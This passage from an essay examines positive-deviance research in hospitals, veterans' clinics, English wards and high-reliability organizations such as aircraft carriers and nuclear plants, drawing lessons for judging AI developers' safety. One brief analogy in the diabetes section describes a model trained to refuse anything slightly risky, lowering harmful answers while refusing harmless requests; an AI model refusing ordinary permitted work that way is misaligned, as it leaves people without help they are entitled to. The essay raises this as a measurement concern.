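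Defenders of the campaign replied that the patients had changed. Krumholz, one of its leaders, pointed out that the number of people having the procedure had grown rapidly. Suppose that faster treatment lowers the death rate among a hospital's usual patients from 5 to 4 percent. If the hospital also starts treating a sicker group half as large, and 7 percent of them die, its overall death rate will still be 5 percent, even though both groups may be better off.

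In *Relation between door-to-balloon times and mortality after primary percutaneous coronary intervention*, Nallamothu, Normand and colleagues (2015), including Bradley and Krumholz, tested this explanation on 150,116 procedures at 423 hospitals. Between 2005 and 2011, the number of patients having the procedure at these hospitals grew by 55 percent. The median door-to-balloon time fell from 86 to 63 minutes, yet the risk-adjusted death rate in the hospital rose from 4.7 to 5.3 percent, and deaths within six months among patients aged 65 or older rose from 12.9 to 14.4 percent. For individual patients, however, each 10-minute reduction was associated with 8 percent lower odds of dying in the hospital and 6 percent lower odds of dying within six months.

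This is good evidence that the national average can hide a benefit, but it leaves two difficulties. One is that the rising death rates were already adjusted for the patient differences that the registry recorded, so a changing mix of patients can explain the rise only if the newer patients were sicker in ways the registry missed. That is plausible but hard to check. *Annual Trends in Total Ischemic Time and One-Year Fatalities* reports mixed evidence from Poland. As delays fell between 2006 and 2013, the average age of patients rose and more of them had diabetes, but fewer had a cardiac arrest before reaching the hospital.

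The other difficulty is that slow treatment may be a sign that a patient was already in worse shape. Doctors may have to stabilize someone or settle an uncertain diagnosis before they can start. *Re-examining the effect of door-to-balloon delay on STEMI outcomes*, an Australian study of 4,343 patients, addressed this problem. With ordinary adjustments, patients who waited more than 90 minutes had 2.8 more deaths in the hospital per 100 than those who did not. When the researchers tried to allow for unmeasured differences, the estimate rose to 20.7, with a confidence interval from 2.6 fewer deaths to 44 more. Both estimates link delay to more deaths, but the second is so imprecise that we learn little from it about the size of the effect.

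The dispute continues. *The Irreversible March of Time* (2025), a review of treatment delays, refers to a "door-to-balloon paradox" and favors Menees and Gurm's explanation that the time before arrival matters more. Faster treatment very probably saves some patients, given what doctors know about how heart muscle dies, but there is no evidence that the campaign lowered the national death rate.

### What a process measure can miss

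Door-to-balloon time is about as good as process measures get. It is precise, hospitals control it, and there is a clear biological reason why it should affect survival. Even so, a large improvement in it did not visibly improve survival. The statistical test in Bradley's study could not have revealed this, because it examined only what makes hospitals faster. The belief that faster hospitals lose fewer patients came from other research.

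Hospitals' efforts to improve on the measure also caused problems that it did not capture. Menees and Gurm reported more false alarms, in which hospitals rush patients with some other illness into the procedure room before anyone has examined them properly. Nallamothu once found that a patient in the procedure room had a perforated bowel. The rate of false alarms would make a good balancing measure, and Menees and Gurm recommended tracking it. They also argued that a goal almost every hospital meets should no longer be a performance measure, since it cannot be used to distinguish good hospitals from average ones.

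One remedy is to measure more of the process. The cardiologist Matthew Roe told American Medical News (2010) that hospitals watching only door-to-balloon time had a "myopic view of their care". He pointed to a composite score for whether patients received every recommended treatment. *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators*, a study of 118,075 British patients, provides some support for composites. Of the 16 quality indicators the researchers could calculate, 11 were significantly associated with fewer deaths within 30 days, and the composite had the strongest association. But patients with high composite scores had 96 percent lower odds of dying than those with a score of zero. Better care can hardly explain so large a gap. A likelier explanation for much of it is that people who die soon after arriving do not live long enough to receive every treatment.

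This problem is likely to be worse when comparing AI developers by their practices. Every developer could adopt the same pre-release tests without its models doing any less harm, and researchers would have no records as complete as hospital death records to check.

### Starting from death rates

Bradley's team also applied the method to patient outcomes, measured by the share of heart-attack patients who die within 30 days, adjusted for how ill they were. This death rate is much harder to improve than door-to-balloon time because it depends on everything that happens to a patient in the hospital and for weeks afterward.

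For the first stage, Curry, Spatz and colleagues (2011), in *What Distinguishes Top-Performing Hospitals in Acute Myocardial Infarction Mortality Rates?*, chose hospitals that had ranked in the top or bottom 5 percent two years in a row. This time the design included a comparison group. They visited seven of the best hospitals, where death rates were 11 to 14 percent, and four of the worst, where they were 18 to 21 percent.

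The researchers interviewed 158 staff members and found that the two groups of hospitals differed in culture but not systematically in protocols. Both groups had clinical guidelines, rapid-response teams and quality committees, in various combinations. Staff at the best hospitals described shared goals, senior managers who paid for improvements and used data, nurses who felt free to challenge doctors, good communication between departments, and learning from mistakes without looking for someone to blame. At one of the worst hospitals, a case manager had seen three chief executives in seven years. At another, the head of the emergency department had watched a doctor hand his coat to a nurse, who stood in the corner holding it while he examined the patient.

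These descriptions may be biased, because the hospitals knew why the researchers had chosen them. People who know that their organization gets excellent results tend to describe its culture and leadership favorably, which psychologists call the halo effect, and people at a failing hospital may do the opposite. Curry and colleagues answer that they saw no sign of such bias in what staff said about protocols, and that bias would be unlikely to affect only some topics. I do not find this convincing, because a halo effect should show up in opinions, such as how well departments communicate, rather than in facts, such as whether a hospital has a rapid-response team.

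The two groups also worked under different constraints. Six of the seven best hospitals were teaching hospitals, compared with one of the four worst. The worst hospitals also had trouble attracting experienced staff. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine the role of money.

The second stage was a survey of 537 hospitals, which Bradley, Curry and colleagues (2012) describe in *Hospital strategies for reducing risk-standardized mortality rates in acute myocardial infarction*. Five features had a significant association with lower death rates:

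- Having both physician and nurse champions for better care, instead of nurse champions alone, went with a rate 0.88 percentage points lower.
- Encouraging clinicians to solve problems creatively went with a rate 0.84 points lower.
- Holding monthly meetings with ambulance staff to review cases went with a rate 0.70 points lower.
- Always having a cardiologist on site went with a rate 0.54 points lower.
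- Not training intensive-care nurses to cover the procedure room as well went with a rate 0.44 points lower.

Fewer than 10 percent of hospitals reported at least four of these. The effects are modest but worth having. The largest is about a sixth of the 5.2-point gap between hospitals near the top and bottom (the 5th and 95th percentiles) from 2006 to 2009.

Most items on the list are specific practices, whereas the hospital visits had suggested that culture mattered and protocols did not. The results probably differ because nobody could detect a difference of less than one point by visiting 11 hospitals. The larger sample also made it possible to test one cultural feature, creative problem solving, in a way that the door-to-balloon study had not tested culture. But the link between a practice and the outcome is much less direct here than with a phone call that saves 14 minutes. A hospital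 with money and good managers may well have a cardiologist on site at night and also have a low death rate for other reasons.

### Trying to change culture

Hospitals were slow to act on these findings. *Strategies to reduce hospital 30-day risk-standardized mortality rates* (Bradley, Sipsma and colleagues, 2014) followed 72 hospitals from 2010 to 2013. The share with both physician and nurse champions rose from 50 to 58 percent, and the share with a cardiologist always on site rose from 14.5 to 23.2 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The clearest increases were in regular training for ambulance crews and in computerized ordering of treatments, which the government was paying hospitals to adopt. Many hospitals cannot afford to keep a cardiologist on site around the clock, though some practices, such as using a single phone call, cost almost nothing.

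If anything, culture seemed to get worse. The share of hospitals reporting that departments did not usually coordinate well rose from 4.2 to 16.2 percent, and the share reporting poor communication rose similarly. The paper describes both changes as significant, although neither meets the stricter threshold (p < 0.01) that the researchers had set because they were making many comparisons. A survey may also be a poor way to measure culture. In the full 2013 sample of 378 hospitals, 87 percent said that they usually or always encouraged creative problem solving, so this answer does little to distinguish excellent hospitals from ordinary ones.

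The team then tried to change culture directly. In *Influencing organisational culture to improve hospital performance in care of patients with acute myocardial infarction* (2018), Curry, Brault and colleagues report on a two-year program in ten hospitals. Culture improved substantially in six of them, where death rates fell by 1.07 percentage points on average, compared with 0.23 points in the other four.

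This is better evidence than a survey taken at one moment, because it links a change in culture to a change in deaths. But it falls well short of proof, since there were only ten hospitals and no control group, and the researchers grouped the hospitals by how the program had gone. A capable new chief executive could have produced the same results by improving both the culture and the care. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to assign the program to some hospitals at random, as Save the Children's evaluators did with communes in Phu Tho.

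## Clinics and wards where outliers were hard to identify or explain

The heart-attack researchers could use a measure that hospitals agreed on and a national registry already recorded. In other parts of medicine, researchers have had to choose among several plausible measures, and their choice has partly determined which organizations looked outstanding. Even when they had a convincing group of outliers, they sometimes struggled to find a concrete practice that distinguished the group from other organizations.

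### Diabetes care for American veterans

In *Identification of outliers and positive deviants for healthcare improvement*, Wilson, Tseng and colleagues (2017) looked for outliers in diabetes overtreatment among 135 facilities of the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US veterans. Doctors lower patients' blood sugar to prevent long-term damage, but lowering it too far can cause hypoglycemia, which is dangerous in frail people. The study covered patients who took insulin or a similarly risky drug and who were at least 75 years old or had kidney disease or dementia. It counted them as overtreated if their last A1c test of the year, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months, was below 6.5 percent.

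Ranking facilities by their raw overtreatment rates would be misleading, because small facilities have more extreme rates by luck. Wilson and colleagues therefore calculated an outlier score for each facility:

(x − np) / √(np(1 − p))

Here n is the number of at-risk patients at the facility, x is the number overtreated, and p is the overtreatment rate across the whole group of facilities. The score is the actual number overtreated minus the expected number, divided by the gap that chance would typically produce. Suppose the overall rate is 20 percent. A facility with 400 at-risk patients should have about 80 overtreated, give or take 8. If it has 64, its score is −2, and chance would produce a score that low or lower about one time in 44. A facility with 100 at-risk patients and 16 overtreated has the same 16 percent rate, but its score is only −1, and chance would produce a score that low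 or lower about one time in six.

In 2009, 14 facilities ranked in the best tenth. Seven of them ranked there again in at least two of the next four years. If the rankings were random each year, we would expect fewer than one of the 14 to do so. But only one facility stayed in the best tenth for all five years, and by the end the original 14 were spread across the whole range, from the best to the worst.

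The results also depended on how the investigators defined success. When they set the threshold for overtreatment at 6 or 7 percent instead of 6.5, the groups of top facilities overlapped only modestly. They also tried two definitions of a consistent outlier. Three facilities met the first, which required ranking in the best tenth every year on more than one version of the measure. Seven met the second, which averaged each facility's results over the five years after adjusting for its region and the complexity of its services. Only two facilities met both.

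Comparing each facility only with similar ones made little difference. Wilson and colleagues suggest this is because primary care doctors treat most diabetes patients, even at facilities with specialists. The choice of threshold was therefore a more serious concern here than the usual worry that the outliers had better resources.

### How quickly a lead fades

Wilson and colleagues' data illustrate regression to the mean. On the main measure, the correlation between facilities' scores was 0.66 to 0.80 for adjacent years, 0.50 to 0.57 for years two apart, and 0.35 for years four apart.

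A facility's predicted later position is its earlier distance from the average multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.35, a facility that was 2 standard deviations better than average in 2009 should be about 0.7 standard deviations better in 2013. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would go from beating 98 percent of facilities to beating 76 percent, which is still good but not exceptional.

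Luck can explain only part of this decline. If each facility's quality were fixed and only luck varied, scores four years apart would correlate as closely as scores one year apart. The steady fall in the correlations suggests that the facilities themselves changed, perhaps because doctors left or managers turned to other problems. An investigator who visits several years after an excellent result may therefore find that the staff no longer do whatever produced it.

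Regression to the mean also raises the scores of poor performers, as it probably did for the malnourished children in Vietnam. A facility 2 standard deviations worse than average should be only 0.7 worse four years later, even if nobody helps it. A fair test of any program therefore needs a control group that starts with equally poor scores. Investigators can also choose outliers using several years of data and then measure those outliers' performance with new data.

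### Low overtreatment and high undertreatment

Wilson and colleagues used undertreatment as a balancing measure, counting patients whose A1c was above 9 percent. Facilities with less overtreatment tended to have more undertreatment, with correlations between −0.3 and −0.5 for the two higher thresholds. The eight facilities that qualified as consistent outliers by at least one method generally had more undertreatment than average among at-risk patients, and the difference was smaller among other diabetes patients.

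Doctors can achieve a low rate of overtreatment by noticing which patients are frail and easing their treatment, or by treating everyone's diabetes loosely, so that fewer patients fall below 6.5 percent and more rise above 9 percent. Only the first approach is worth copying, but the overtreatment rate alone doesn't show which one a clinic used. Wilson and colleagues warn that a "best" practice "may actually reflect a separate 'worst' practice".

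The same problem had already occurred in the opposite direction. For years, quality measures had mostly penalized high blood sugar, which may have encouraged doctors to overtreat. During the study period, overtreatment fell across the veterans' system and undertreatment rose.

One of the eight outliers had an average rate of undertreatment among at-risk patients and a better than average rate among the other patients. It is the obvious place to look for good practices, although picking the best of eight on a second measure adds another risk of being misled by luck. Wilson and colleagues did not go on to study what any of the facilities did.

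Like a clinic that undertreats, an AI developer could achieve a low rate of harmful answers by training its model to refuse anything that looks slightly risky. A suitable balancing measure would be how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Eight English wards for older people

Outliers were also hard to identify in a study of English hospital wards. In *Identifying positively deviant elderly medical wards*, Baxter, Taylor and colleagues (2018) analyzed 34 wards for older people in 13 NHS trusts, which run England's public hospitals. They used a year of data from the NHS Safety Thermometer, a monthly one-day survey in which staff record which patients have any of four harms: pressure ulcers, harm from falls, blood clots in the veins, and urinary infections in patients with catheters. A ward's score is the percentage of patients with none of these.

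The data were convenient but imperfect. Staff could interpret the definitions of harm differently, and according to *Taking the heat or taking the temperature?*, the health service began attaching payments to use of the tool in 2012/13. The researchers also could not adjust for how ill the patients were.

To count as an outlier, a ward had to rank near the top, do better than its own trust, beat the regional average consistently through the year, and score higher than luck would easily explain. Five wards met all these conditions. They scored more than two standard errors above average, but none reached the stricter limit of three. Luck alone would put about one ward in 34 above the lower limit, so most of the five were probably better than average.

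However, they were only somewhat better than the five slightly above-average wards that the researchers chose for comparison. On average, 91.3 percent of their patients were free of the four harms, compared with 87.5 percent on the comparison wards, a difference of about one patient in 26.

As a check, the researchers surveyed 161 staff and 188 patients on nine of these ten wards, without telling them how the wards ranked. Staff on the outlier wards rated their wards' safety higher, averaging 4.2 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7 on the others. Patients' ratings were nearly the same for both groups (4.24 compared with 4.20), and one outlier ward got the lowest patient rating of all nine. A different broad measure of safety might well have produced different outliers.

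In *A qualitative positive deviance study to explore exceptionally safe care*, Baxter, Taylor and colleagues (2019) then tried to find out what the outliers did differently. They held an hour-long group discussion on each of four outlier wards and four comparison wards, with 70 staff in all, from doctors to cleaners. Staff in both groups described much the same tools, such as safety briefings, handover sheets and bedside boards, and the wards differed mostly in how people worked together.

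The researchers listed 14 characteristics that might explain the outliers' results. Staff on the outlier wards said they knew one another personally, felt comfortable asking for help and worked in stable teams. Staff on the comparison wards talked about knowing a colleague's name mainly as a way to get a task done.

Some outlier wards had worked to create these relationships. One invited junior doctors to nursing meetings, included introductions in its daily safety briefing, and changed the pharmacist's schedule so they could attend. Two gave their therapists a workspace on the ward, which led to more informal conversations with nurses and doctors.

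The finding that the tools were alike depends partly on the researchers' judgment. The two groups differed in whether therapists were based on the ward and whether they wrote in patients' medical notes. The researchers set these differences aside because such arrangements would need the trust's approval, and because comparison wards in the same trusts probably had them too. That is reasonable, but these practices would have been easier to check than most of the 14 characteristics listed.

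### Whether the staff and researchers knew

The wards study had better protection against the halo effect than Curry's study of heart-attack deaths, in which staff knew why the researchers had come. During the wards study's discussions, neither the staff nor the researchers knew how the wards ranked. The lead researcher, who had spent 10 to 20 hours on each ward, also ranked the wards by her own impressions before learning the results. Her ranking mostly agreed with the data, which suggests that an outsider could see the differences between the wards.

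The protection ended before the researchers compared the two groups, because by then they had learned which wards were the outliers. Their expectations could bias this step the most, since they had to judge, for example, whether staff on one ward talked about teamwork in a substantially different way from staff on another. Someone who did not know the rankings could have made those comparisons instead.

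Staff may also have had some idea of how their ward was doing without seeing a ranking, since they could notice, for example, that patients rarely fell. A physiotherapist on one outlier ward compared it with wards that performed less well, and the staff surveys agreed fairly well with the official data.

With only eight wards, the differences could also be coincidence. If exactly four wards share a characteristic, the chance that they happen to be the four outliers is 1 in 70. Such a match would be impressive for a single characteristic chosen in advance, but the researchers searched many themes for any difference. Some characteristics on their list also didn't divide the wards neatly. All eight wards discussed working across professions, for example, and only two discussed trust.

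### Testing and copying a culture

Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that their 14 characteristics are hypotheses and would be hard to define and measure. A ward manager who hears that excellent wards have good teamwork may answer that hers does too. Stable teams could also result from safety, since people may stay longer on a ward that is safe and pleasant to work on.

Some of these ideas could still be tested. Hospitals know how often staff leave, so researchers could check whether wards with less turnover have fewer harms. Adding introductions to a safety briefing takes almost no time or money, and researchers could test this change in randomly chosen wards. *Delivering exceptionally safe transitions of care to older people*, a later study of how patients move from hospital to home, again only generates hypotheses.

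Research on maternity care suggests that a whole culture is hard to copy. Liberati, Tarrant and colleagues (2020), in *Seven features of safety in maternity units*, began with a British unit that had one of the country's lowest rates of birth complications. After 143 hours of observation, they described six features of its safety, including teamwork, high technical standards and several ways of spotting problems. The unit had also developed a training program called PROMPT. The researchers then observed five other units that had taken part in a version of PROMPT for preparing trainers.

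None of the five units had all six features, although many appeared to some degree. The training evidently did not reproduce everything about the original unit. But the researchers had not chosen the five for their performance, so these observations are weak evidence about whether units with more of the features are safer. Liberati and colleagues then revised the list to seven features, partly by interviewing 65 clinicians, patients, policymakers and others. Consultation can make such a list clearer and more useful, but it does not test whether the features prevent harm.

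Lewis, McConnell and colleagues (2023) made a more direct test possible in *Health service quality in 2929 facilities in six low-income and middle-income countries*, using data from trained observers who watched consultations and recorded whether staff took basic steps, such as weighing the patient. The best tenth of hospitals completed 81 percent of the steps on average, compared with 44 percent at hospitals below the median. Good management seemed to explain part of the difference. Among the best hospitals, 81 percent held regular management meetings and acted on them, compared with 61 percent of the worst.

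However, after Lewis and colleagues adjusted for country, ownership and other differences, governance was no longer significantly associated with being one of the best hospitals. Of the four broad areas they tested, only supplies and equipment had a significant association. For clinics, governance remained significant.

The estimated association with management was the same in clinics and hospitals, an odds ratio of 1.22. The estimate was more precise for clinics (95 percent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.44) than for hospitals (0.92 to 1.60) because the study had 2,133 clinics and only 796 hospitals. The hospital interval includes 1, which would mean no association, but this does not show that management matters only in clinics. If nearly 800 hospitals are too few to establish whether there is an association, a comparison of twenty AI companies could not detect an effect of this size.

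### The quality of the research

Most health care studies of positive deviance are weaker than the ones on veterans and wards. In a 2015 review, Baxter and colleagues gave the articles an average quality score of 23.3 percent, with a range of 2.1 to 50 percent. Low scores partly reflect poor reporting, so some of the studies may have been better than their scores suggest. But the review also found serious problems with how investigators chose their outliers. One project selected winners of national awards, and another classified 40 percent of its sample as positive deviants, which is too large a share to be exceptional.

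Staff-led projects tended to score lower than those run by outside researchers, mainly because their articles left out a lot of detail. Most articles on preventing drug-resistant infections in veterans' hospitals did not make clear which unusual behaviors the staff had discovered.

### Hand hygiene in São Paulo

The most favorable evidence for the method in health care comes from a controlled trial. *Positive Deviance: A New Strategy for Improving Hand Hygiene Compliance* (Marra, Guastelli and colleagues, 2010) studied two similar 20-bed step-down units, for patients who no longer need intensive care but are too ill for an ordinary ward, at a private hospital in São Paulo. Electronic counters recorded every use of the hand-gel dispensers, so the results did not depend on staff reports.

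For the first three months, the researchers only took measurements, and they found no significant difference between the units. They then introduced positive deviance in the east unit, while the west unit served as a control. According to Baxter and Lawton, nurse managers picked out staff with good hand hygiene, and the unit met twice a month to discuss what worked and what needed to improve. Staff made videos, looked at infection rates and decided to track individual performance so they could compete with one another.

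During these three months, staff used the dispensers 62 times per patient per day in the east unit and about 34 times in the west unit. The east unit had 6.5 infections per 1,000 patient-days, and the west unit had 12.7. When the researchers then introduced the approach in the west unit too, the significant differences disappeared, as one would expect if it worked.

But the near-doubling exaggerates how much the program improved hand hygiene. Rupp and Kalil (2010), in *Positive Deviance and Hand Hygiene*, pointed out that use in the east unit started at 47 times a day, so it rose by about a third. Much of the gap between the units arose because use in the west unit fell before the program started there. When the west unit adopted the program, use there only returned to its original level.

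Rupp and Kalil also noted that antibiotic use in the east unit rose by 52 percent even as infections fell, which is odd if better hygiene was keeping patients healthier. Marra and two colleagues replied that the proper comparison was between the units at the same time, and that patients in both needed similar amounts of nursing care during the key period. That comparison rules out changes that affected both units equally, but it does not explain why hand hygiene in the control unit got worse.

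The infection result is also based on few infections. Even if every bed had been full for three months, the reported rates would mean only about 12 infections in one unit and 23 in the other. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but each group had only one unit, so any other change in either unit could have contributed to it.

Staff continued the program in both units for another year. Baxter and Lawton report that hand-gel use at least doubled from its baseline and that infections fell significantly. These results are encouraging, but there was no longer a control unit for comparison.

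The trial is reasonable evidence that this kind of program can improve hand hygiene, at least for a while. It is much weaker evidence about what the best staff did differently, because the program also included regular meetings, feedback and competition. Those might have worked just as well if the managers had picked the participants at random.

### Other infection-control programs

Other hospitals have reported similar successes. *Positive deviance in infection prevention and control* (Alzunitan, Edmond and colleagues, 2020), which Marra co-wrote, reviewed 14 studies and classified them all as before-and-after research. Hand hygiene improved in all eight studies that measured it, and overall infection rates fell in four of the five that measured them. The hand hygiene results may be so consistent partly because hospitals have less reason to write up a program that failed.

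A Canadian project had more mixed results. Reason, Rykert and Gardam (2011), in *Using positive deviance (PD) to reduce antibiotic resistant organisms*, report that organizational restructuring prevented one of six hospital sites from carrying out the program. At three of the other five, infections with resistant organisms fell by 25 to 64 percent. Rates did not change at the fourth, and the fifth had an outbreak. The project had no control hospitals, so it is hard to know how much positive deviance affected these results.

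*Using a Positive Deviance Approach to Influence the Culture of Patient Safety* describes a more careful study with randomly selected wards. Over five months, 110 staff on the intervention wards took part in the inquiry and suggested more than 210 ideas for preventing infections. In later surveys, safety culture scores fell on the control wards but held steady on the intervention wards. However, the control wards had started with significantly higher scores. If part of that difference was due to chance, a general decline in morale combined with regression to the mean could have produced the same result even if the program had no effect.

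## Aircraft carriers and nuclear plants

Researchers who study clinics and wards can count hundreds of infections, falls and blood tests. That is impossible for a technology that only a few organizations run and whose worst accidents happen once in several decades, if at all. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied organizations that run such technologies and have excellent reputations. This work is the nearest precedent for studying AI developers, which are also few and whose most feared accidents have not happened.

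### The Berkeley studies

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began investigating why some organizations avoided disasters that seemed inevitable. They used the term "high-reliability organizations" for those said to run hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than expected. They studied the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility with a large power grid and a nuclear plant.

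The team seems to have chosen the three organizations more for their reputation and accessibility than for their measured safety. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) calls them "unusually salient examples" of organizations that almost never fail, but does not compare their accident rates with those of similar organizations. La Porte was a former Marine pilot, and Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* credits him with getting the team onto two carriers.

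The researchers followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise* through their training and across the Pacific, mostly watching. Roberts explains in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that questionnaires would have been of little use, because writing one requires some idea of what is going on.

The researchers expected a rigid hierarchy but found one only on paper. Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing until they agreed. Even the lowest-ranking sailors on the flight deck had a duty to halt flights if they saw a danger, and nobody punished them if they were wrong. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so. That turnover should have been dangerous, but with constant retraining, newcomers kept questioning routines while long-serving petty officers defended the ones that worked.

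The crews checked one another during landings. A landing jet hooks a cable stretched across the deck, and the crew must set each of the four engines that control the cables to suit that aircraft. A bad setting can tear out the jet's hook or let the jet roll into the sea. As many as a dozen people listened as the crew called out and repeated the settings. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced deck crew thought the whole fleet had made six or seven errors this serious in twenty years.

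The organizational psychologist Karl Weick soon joined the project. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the research into five traits, which are now the usual description of a high-reliability organization:

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat small errors as signs of bigger trouble and spell out which mistakes must never happen.
- Reluctance to simplify: they distrust easy explanations, such as "pilot error".
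- Sensitivity to operations: managers know what is happening on the front line and how one team's work affects another's.
- Commitment to resilience: the organization expects errors and practices containing them.
- Deference to expertise: in an emergency, the people who know most about the problem make the decisions, whatever their rank.

### Successes without comparators

The Berkeley group completed the second of Bradley's four steps, studying admired organizations in depth, without a sound version of the first. It also had no comparators, and Rochlin and colleagues admitted that their comparisons with other organizations were far from complete. Some thirty years later, Roberts wrote that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the result the research is supposed to explain. Studies that choose only successes are open to survivorship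 bias.

The chosen organizations also had accidents. The *Enterprise* ran aground on a rock off San Diego around the time of the study. Rochlin and colleagues thought this might be partly due to a demanding exercise that combined two the Navy usually held separately. Roberts lists the explosion of a PG&E gas pipeline in San Bruno, California, among the failures that show why reliability matters. Neither accident contradicts what the researchers saw, since they had studied flight decks rather than navigation, and electricity rather than gas. But an excellent unit is weak evidence that the organization around it is excellent, and Roberts acknowledges that the units may not have been representative.

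It is also unclear what counts as a high-reliability organization. Roberts and Denise Rousseau, as quoted in Paradies (2022), proposed asking how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not. An organization qualified if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Almost any airline would pass, because fatal crashes are much rarer than one in ten thousand flights. Rochlin later offered six criteria, but most concern the demands on an organization, such as having to stay safe to be allowed to operate, so an organization could meet them and still have a poor record. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins discussed this difficulty in *The Problem of Defining High Reliability Organisations* (2009), and has called such organizations "very elusive creatures" that exist more in theory than in reality.

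The most damaging objection to copying these organizations comes from *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009). It argues that the organizations the Berkeley group studied were safe partly because of unusual advantages. La Porte himself had described them as having "nearly full knowledge" of their technology, which changed slowly. Safety was also close to being their purpose. Air traffic control exists to keep aircraft apart, and a carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with little loss. A company that must sell products before its rivals do has a harder time putting safety first.

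Rochlin and colleagues would dispute part of this. They thought carriers faced the sharpest conflict between safety and performance of any organization they studied, and they described how jets, angled decks and new landing systems had forced crews to relearn their work. Leveson and colleagues reply that carriers went through only a few such major changes in nearly 75 years. AI developers release new models several times a year and cannot fully explain how those models work, so they differ from carriers in both respects much more than most industries do.

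Some of the safety also came from engineering. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. According to Flight Safety Australia, 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and 7 in 2015. The Navy also adopted better decks and landing aids during that period. A visitor who asked only about attitudes and teamwork would miss these causes.

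Attempts to introduce the five traits elsewhere have produced little good evidence. After an official review urged mines in Queensland, Australia, to adopt them, the Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021) summarized the research. One search of nearly 1,500 papers had found a lot of theory, little about how to apply it and even less about whether any success lasted. A US government review of 20 articles on hospitals found that serious safety events fell after hospitals adopted high-reliability programs, but the reviewers rated the evidence as weak because the hospitals had made other changes at the same time.

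### Accidents built into the system

The Berkeley group was partly answering the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that some disasters were unavoidable however good the staff. He developed this idea, called normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow called a system interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if trouble spreads faster than people can intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into a catastrophe. Adding backups may not help, since they make the system more complex and encourage people to take risks. Before the *Challenger* disaster, for example, managers took comfort from a second rubber seal behind the first, but both failed.

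If Perrow is right, a study of outliers in such an industry will mostly find organizations that have been lucky. But his theory has serious problems. Leveson and colleagues point out that he put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous category, though both have had few accidents for their numbers, and put manufacturing in the safest, though refineries and chemical plants have had many. Perrow conceded that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science*, concludes that the theory "fails to explain any real accident".

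In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, so on its record this is one of the safest systems in the world. Sagan looked for near-accidents and found many. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, false warnings led pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under nuclear attack. On another occasion, an unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for the nuclear bombs on his aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells an incident at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch when the missile crisis began. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base and then went ahead with the test, which the Soviet Union could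 have mistaken for an attack.

Leveson and colleagues observe that one can read such incidents as proof of luck or as proof that the defenses worked. The better reading depends on how many safeguards remained each time, which outsiders rarely know. Sagan also found that cover-ups kept people from learning about some incidents.

### How little a clean record shows

Some arithmetic shows why accident records are such a poor way to find outliers. Suppose an organization has the same chance, p, of a disaster every year. Its chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95 percent standard, the highest risk compatible with a clean record is the one at which so long a run would happen only one time in 20:

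(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Ten clean years are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of about 30 percent (26 percent without the approximation). The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to show that.

Comparing organizations is harder still. If one has a 1 percent risk of an accident each year and another has a 5 percent risk, the safer one has a 90 percent chance of a decade without an accident, and the other has a 60 percent chance. An investigator who picked organizations with accident-free decades would pick the riskier one two-thirds as often as the safer one, and could then wrongly credit its habits for its record.

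By the same rule, a clean record is more informative when it covers more separate chances to fail. Each of the million settings on the *Enterprise* was such a chance, so the ship's clean record puts the rate of errors that destroy an aircraft below about three in a million. When Leveson and colleagues wrote, the world had gone just over 60 years without an accidental nuclear detonation, which only puts the yearly risk below about 5 percent.

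There is less data for AI developers. The twenty companies that promised to publish safety policies have operated for a combined total of roughly 50 company-years since May 2024. If none had caused a catastrophe in that time, the average risk could still be 6 percent per company per year. For a single company, two and a half years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly risk of about 70 percent.

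### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Major accidents at American nuclear plants are also too rare to show which plants are safer. The country has had around 100 reactors for most of the time since Three Mile Island, and they have accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident on that scale. That record puts the average risk per reactor below about one in 1,300 a year, but 40 years without such an accident at one reactor only puts that reactor's risk below about 7 percent a year. To compare the safety of plants, the industry has to look at more frequent events.

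Much of this work falls to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded after Three Mile Island to police themselves. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists INPO's four main programs: on-site evaluations, training and accreditation, analysis and exchange of information about events, and direct assistance.

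The evaluators include experienced staff from other plants. They compare a plant with INPO's standards and write up any serious gap as an "area for improvement". INPO also gives each plant an unpublished rating from 1 to 5. Between visits, it collects data on equipment, power output and events. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, says a station can use these data to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. When INPO finds a plant doing something especially well, it passes the practice on to the others, which makes INPO something close to a permanent positive deviance program.

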